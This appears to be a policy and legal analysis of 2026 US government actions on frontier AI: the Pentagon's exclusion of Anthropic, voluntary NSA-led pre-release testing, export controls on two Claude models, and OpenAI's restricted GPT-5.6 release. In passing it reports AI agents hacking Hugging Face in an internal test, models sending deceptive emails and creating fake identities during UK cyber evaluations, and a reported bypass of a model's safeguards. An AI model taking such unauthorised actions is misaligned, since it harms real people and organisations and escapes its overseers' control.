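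The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in the statute. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

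Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. That part of the ruling looks safe on appeal.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. The concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin expressly allowed, but it doesn't explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

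### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. In September, they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

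Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute's definition. But the judges concluded that the 2018 Act does not require an adversary or a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation by Anthropic. It dismissed the point that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, because the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic will train them. The court also observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could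 make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It also held that any mistake in giving notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused in June to change his decision.

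Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing a restriction in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

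The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law says "adversary". But its theory does not fit the facts well. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over two contractual limits, and a contract does not change how software functions. Training does change how it functions, but every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If ordinary safety training counts as manipulation, a defense secretary could threaten almost any frontier developer with exclusion.

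A developer could add a refusal to its model to satisfy a regulator, and the Pentagon could then treat that refusal as a security risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate systemic risks.

The retaliation question is closer. The Pentagon's best evidence is Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the clause. The ultimatum did not mention the company's public statements. However, the dispute was already in the news, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. Since the official justification cites that speech, it is hard to accept that speech played no part. The Pentagon might still have proved that it would have excluded Anthropic anyway, but the majority went further and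 found no causal link.

### Further review

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes its arguments about the meaning of the statute, the lack of notice, due process and free speech. The due process argument may be the strongest. Anthropic complains that it "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The D.C. Circuit has held that such organizations are entitled to advance notice unless the government shows a specific need for urgency, and in August it applied the same requirement to Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

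In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November. The losing side could then go to the Supreme Court. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order from March is also pending in the Ninth Circuit, so both rulings could still be overturned.

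For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Other agencies may still use Claude, and military contractors may use it for their other work.

### What happens when a contract sets the rules

Contracts can change the rules for AI faster than legislation. Anthropic obtained limits on military AI without waiting for Congress, and Hegseth set out to remove such limits from the whole market with a memo. California took more than a year to get from SB 1047 to SB 53, with a veto and an expert report in between.

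A contract's limits bind only the parties to it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If one of them supplies a similar model without the limits, Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of certain operations but may not prevent them. A statute banning mass surveillance with AI would apply to every supplier and still bind the Pentagon after a contract expired.

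The public also had no say. Elected lawmakers should decide whether the military may let an AI system choose whom to kill, but here a cabinet official and a company's executives tried to settle the question by email. People learned about the terms largely because the negotiations broke down. This should make supporters of Anthropic's limits uncomfortable too, because another company could use the same bargaining power to demand terms they dislike.

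In an ordinary negotiation, either side can walk away if it dislikes the terms. Anthropic could afford to lose an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years, but it estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". At $2 billion, the penalty for refusing would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. The government also has powers outside procurement, including the export controls it used on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

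The Pentagon was not entirely free to end the relationship either. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while the military found a replacement. In April, news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. Excluding a company harms national security when it deprives the military of a leading model, and the government's interest in Mythos suggests that the harm is significant.

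Some of the commercial damage spread to other companies. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns about the sanctions, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. These accounts are stronger evidence than Anthropic's revenue forecast, though they come from parties that wanted the sanctions lifted. A start-up without Anthropic's money would have found it much harder to fight in two courts for most of a year.

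### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had accepted principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the full contract and knowing how officials apply it.

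OpenAI was negotiating under Hegseth's January policy, which now applies to any developer selling AI services to the Pentagon. A company can still ask for technical safeguards or a statement of principles, but Anthropic's dispute has shown the risk of insisting on a prohibition. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so opinion within those companies is not uniform.

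### What the dispute implies for a joint AI project

Some proposals would bring government and developers much closer together. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. A 2025 paper proposed a US-led project that would combine allied governments with private companies. Such a project might improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but it would make a dispute like Anthropic's harder to resolve, because the company could not easily leave or be replaced. The founding law would need to specify which uses are forbidden, who settles disagreements and what happens to the models if a partner withdraws. A promise of "all lawful uses" would not be enough for allies, since their laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons differ from American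 law and from one another's.

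## Voluntary federal testing before release

Some voluntary agreements let federal officials test models before their developers release them, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a finished model. By May 2026, CAISI had such testing agreements with five leading American developers. In June, President Trump ordered officials to design a second, more secretive review built around the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers may decline to take part in either.

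### What developers agreed to with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both companies agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025.

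Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the Commerce Department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The agreements provide for testing before release, assessments afterwards and related research.

CAISI can draw on specialists from other parts of the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS, which brings in experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Some of them have information that a private evaluator may not have access to. For example, if a model answers a question about nuclear weapons, an Energy Department scientist can judge whether the answer would help someone build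 one.

In one of its clearest successes, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A regulator with the power to issue orders probably would not have got them fixed sooner.

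CAISI depends on developers' goodwill because it cannot demand a model, postpone a release or order a fix. A developer could hand over a model two days before launch and release it regardless of what the testers found.

The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency either, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The institute still published some results, including joint reports with its British counterpart in late 2024 on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could test without an agreement because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

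CAISI's current staff and budget are hard to establish. In 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute, less than the roughly $14 million that a single training run at the EU's threshold would cost. Axios says Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days, before Chris Fall took the job.

### How Mythos changed the administration's position

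In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

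Under Glasswing, a private company decided which organisations could prepare first. A bank or power company outside the programme would have to wait, even if its failure could hurt millions of people. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe officials' fear that attackers could use models like Mythos to find weaknesses across the economy before defenders knew about them. The administration had mostly left developers alone before Mythos. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a large part in AI policy and supported an order on early testing.

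Trump almost signed that order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

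Trump's own supporters disagreed about it. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory. Officials kept drafting. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) mentions a draft order on AI security dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony. Trump signed the final version on 2 June. It allows a review of up to 30 days, down from the 90 days proposed in the leaked draft.

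### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Under the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

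The NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the design of the scheme. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

The public can wait longer than the 30 days. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 September and the officials use the full period, trusted partners would get it on 1 October. If those partners then spend three weeks repairing their systems, the public release would come on 22 October, 51 days after the review began. Under the 90-day draft, it would have come on 21 December. Hayes and colleagues add that customers may face a known security flaw for an extra month when the fix comes with the next model.

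Trump wrote into the order that nothing in its testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Hayes and colleagues find no penalty in the order for a developer that refuses testing, and no power to block a release. But the testing section does not stop officials from using other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. OpenAI then agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

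The order also reduced CAISI's independence. About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays that report, some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was still expected to test models and share its findings inside the government.

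Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because outside researchers build on its findings and businesses can use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). His argument is strong for models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can already download and attack, but weaker for an unreleased American model, because attackers might learn from a detailed report what to try first.

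### The framework that officials kept from the public

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official acknowledged that unclassified material existed but said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone.

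On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a group of companies. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to the arrangement. People familiar with the discussions described parts of the arrangement to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* has the fullest account, and Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, covers the tests.

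| | Order of 2 June | Reported or still unknown in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | NSA sets a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term clearly defined |
| Tests | Classified measures of cyber capability | Tests of hacking ability; metrics and reporting of results undisclosed |
| Stage of development | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | As close to public release as possible |
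| Security during review | Confidentiality and protection against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | Several agencies | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Names unknown; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |

The limits on employees' access could matter more than the 30-day delay. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review. That would reduce the risk from companies' internal use of models before release, which most laws barely address. It would also hinder developers' research, which increasingly relies on their newest models.

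Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework from four federal bodies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Trump's order makes only the benchmarking of models classified, not the procedures for access or for choosing partners. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

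Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the trusted partners, and certain records about a related programme for sharing information on software flaws. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would withhold all of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

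There seems to be no public record of which models, if any, have gone through the review since August. OpenAI released its Astra model about a month after the meeting, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA had tested it or, if so, what the results were.

### What early access can catch

Voluntary testing has the advantage of speed. Officials completed the framework within 60 days of the order. They needed no new statute and did not have to write a definition of a frontier model that would remain valid through years of technical change. The NSA also knows about foreign hacking tools and unpublished software flaws, so it can test for dangers that a developer might not think of.

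Cooperation may also produce better tests. To find out what malicious users could do with a model, testers often need a version with some safeguards switched off, as well as help from the engineers who built it. A company that expected a fine or a ban might share as little as it could.

But a review that starts when a model is nearly ready to launch comes too late to address dangers during internal testing. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, well before any release of the experimental model involved. The order also selects models by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

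The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That leaves out the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials, though a voluntary American review was unlikely to cover them anyway. It also leaves out American open models, which are the hardest to correct after release.

Testing capacity is another constraint. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be reviewing an average of two models at a time if each review took 30 days, and six if each took 90. Shortening the review therefore eased the workload but gave testers less time with each model. The order itself provided no funding, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the technical work.

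Government testing can also cause accidents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. A federal store of sensitive information about frontier models would also attract foreign spies. The American framework reportedly requires secure storage and access logs, which are a sensible start, but testers also need to control what the models can reach.

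### Who benefits from the secrecy

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some parts, but object to sharing the rest only with the largest companies. They say this could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

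Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could suggest changes to rules that their smaller competitors have never seen, and can plan releases around those rules. A start-up that may soon build a covered model has to guess how long a review would take and what security it would need to pay for.

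Excluding open models has mixed effects on competition. Their developers avoid a delay that closed developers may accept. But some fear that customers will prefer models the government has checked, and they do not know whether they could submit their own. Being a trusted partner may be even more valuable than having a model checked. A security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals do can be first to find and fix flaws in its customers' systems, and nobody outside the process knows how officials choose the partners.

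The administration has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that reason does not apply to the length of a review, the officials in charge or how a company applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. Bank supervisors keep many examination results confidential but publish the rules banks must follow. The administration could do the same. The September safety pledge at the White House shows that developers are willing to make some commitments in public.

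Representative Lori Trahan would move the testing to a civilian agency, where she thinks Congress and the public could question it more easily. CAISI would be an obvious choice if it could publish again and still draw on the NSA's expertise.

### Whether blocking a mild order leads to harsher rules

Sacks's worry about licensing has some basis. As Hayes and colleagues warn, terms that start as voluntary can end up in government contracts and industry standards. The federal government is also an important customer for frontier models, and after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer might hesitate to refuse a request from the NSA. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

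Between the cancelled ceremony and the June signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that opponents of the order were defeating their own purpose. Without an agreed process, officials would still seek access to frontier models, but privately and on terms that varied from case to case. Then, after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House under pressure would improvise much harsher rules. They accepted that a review would slow releases and let officials favour some companies, but thought the cyber threat justified these drawbacks.

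The export order against Anthropic came within three weeks of their article, which supports their prediction about improvisation. The timing does not show that a voluntary order prevents improvisation, because Trump had already signed one. The framework was not ready by then, so the summer's events did not fairly test whether a working process would restrain officials.

Their argument also assumed that people would be able to contest the rules before a crisis. The administration has not published its framework, so only the companies that have read it can contest it. Publishing the seven pages would give the order a much better chance of doing what they hoped.

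### What a court could review

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes that the government has not identified a statute behind the framework and warns, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The missing statute matters less if the framework really is voluntary, because officials generally don't need a special law to ask a company for early access to a product. They would need one to forbid a release or to decide who may buy the model.

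A direct legal challenge to the framework would face several obstacles. The order creates no rights enforceable in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, courts can usually review only final action that determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The NSA's decision that a model is covered may have no such consequences, since the developer can ignore it and release the model anyway. A company that officials rejected as a trusted partner could probably show commercial harm, but a judge would have no published standard for finding the rejection unlawful.

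The developer would have a stronger case if officials used threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies, even informally, to punish or suppress speech. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that a court will examine officials' motives when the evidence is good. A developer would still have to prove the threat and show that it affected speech, and courts have not settled to what extent releasing a model counts as speech.

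If agencies treated the framework as binding, a developer could argue that they had made a rule without the public notice and comment that the Act normally requires. The government would reply that the Act exempts military functions. FOIA adds some protection, because if an agency fails to publish a rule that it should have published, it may not use the rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. This protection would help a start-up more than OpenAI or Google, whose staff attended the August briefing.

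For now, courts can more easily review the government's secrecy about the framework than the testing itself. In a FOIA case, a judge decides afresh whether the government may withhold a record and can read it in private. The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework: properly classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged communications within the government.

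The last of these looks weak because the document is final and officials reviewed it with outside companies. The claim of classification seems hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though the government can sometimes classify a document after it has been requested. The second exemption may be the hardest for Protect Democracy to overcome if the government invokes the law that shields the NSA's activities, which courts read broadly. A judge could still order the release of any parts the exemptions do not cover, such as the procedure for submitting a model.

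## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. The department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to require a licence before any foreigner could use the models. The controls lasted 18 days. While they were in force, OpenAI agreed to let officials approve the first customers for its new model.

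### From the June letter to the return of both models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026) but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for general use and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

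At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

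The order left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

Daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5. A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

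The relief came with commitments from Anthropic. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase he did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic has publicly promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It also trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Neither side has announced a penalty for breaking the promises, though Lutnick could reimpose restrictions with another letter.

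### Two accounts of the flaw

The government has not published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side of the story as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

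Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, already known software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later acknowledged that in one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

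Anthropic seems to have the stronger case. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the controls, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and Amazon, as a major investor in the company, had little financial reason to raise a false alarm.

Semafor reports that officials were also concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), a government relations strategist mentions a separate, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with it. An export licence makes more sense as a response to the risk of a foreign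 rival obtaining a model than as a response to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could exploit just as easily.

### How an export letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes its controls, but it can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence to export a named item.

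BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But the letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign person.

The letter also relied on the deemed export rule, under which a company can export controlled technology without sending it abroad, by revealing it to a foreigner who is in the United States. For example, showing a controlled chip design to a French engineer in Texas can count as exporting it to France. The rule exempts permanent residents.

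Lutnick cited two provisions as authority. One, a section of the 2018 Act, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress wanted officials to identify such technologies through an interagency process with public comment. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

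The other provision lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking ability gives this concern some basis. But it finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country. The government could answer that a Chinese agency might open an account through a company in Canada. That risk helps justify a worldwide rule for customers abroad, but it is a poor reason to deny a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters access to the models.

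### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a lease. The model runs on a server in the United States, which sends back a few paragraphs of text. To call this an export, the government has to identify something controlled that crossed the border or that Anthropic released to a foreigner. It could name the model's weights, its output, or access to the model.

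The weights are the easiest to fit into the regulations. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so emailing a copy to Toronto would be a real transfer of technology. Letting a foreign employee work directly with them is probably a deemed export. A Biden administration rule had put certain model weights on the control list, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. The rescission did not necessarily invalidate the letter, because BIS can use an is-informed letter for items that are on no specific list. But the Toronto lawyer never receives the weights, and a control on them would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its customers.

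The models' outputs do cross the border, and the regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, so detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The lease summary plainly does not qualify, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts about the flaw.

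The order had to cover remote access to reach ordinary customers, but this part of it has the weakest support. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS distinguished potential access to technology from a release that actually reveals it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked this power. But Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't settle the matter.

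The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from object code, the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy what makes a model valuable. This is a reason to change the regulations, but it does not show that they already cover distillation.

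Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the others. If customers never receive the model when they use it, Anthropic has not made the model itself widely available.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, which discusses the published text, concludes that the legal backing was "novel and uncertain". The two disagree less than those phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export, and the essay agrees that access to weights probably counts as a release. The order therefore had a fairly strong legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights, but was probably unlawful for customers who only sent questions.

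### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. The company's developers include Canadians working in Canada, and it said that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

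Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It also claimed that Fable 5 was protected "informational material", which Congress exempted from the president's control in a law on economic sanctions. The second argument was weaker because Lutnick had relied on the 2018 Act, which has no such exemption.

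Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court has ruled on that question. Anthropic, already in litigation with the Pentagon in two courts, chose to negotiate.

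The next company to sue will also have fewer grounds, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. The company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it cannot win just by showing that they reasoned badly. Much of what the export order did has weak legal support, but officials could repeat it with a fair chance that no court would rule in time.

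### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

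On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI proposed names and officials responded to them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI assessed that the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 had not reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. That version had found bugs in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own.

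OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted it as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

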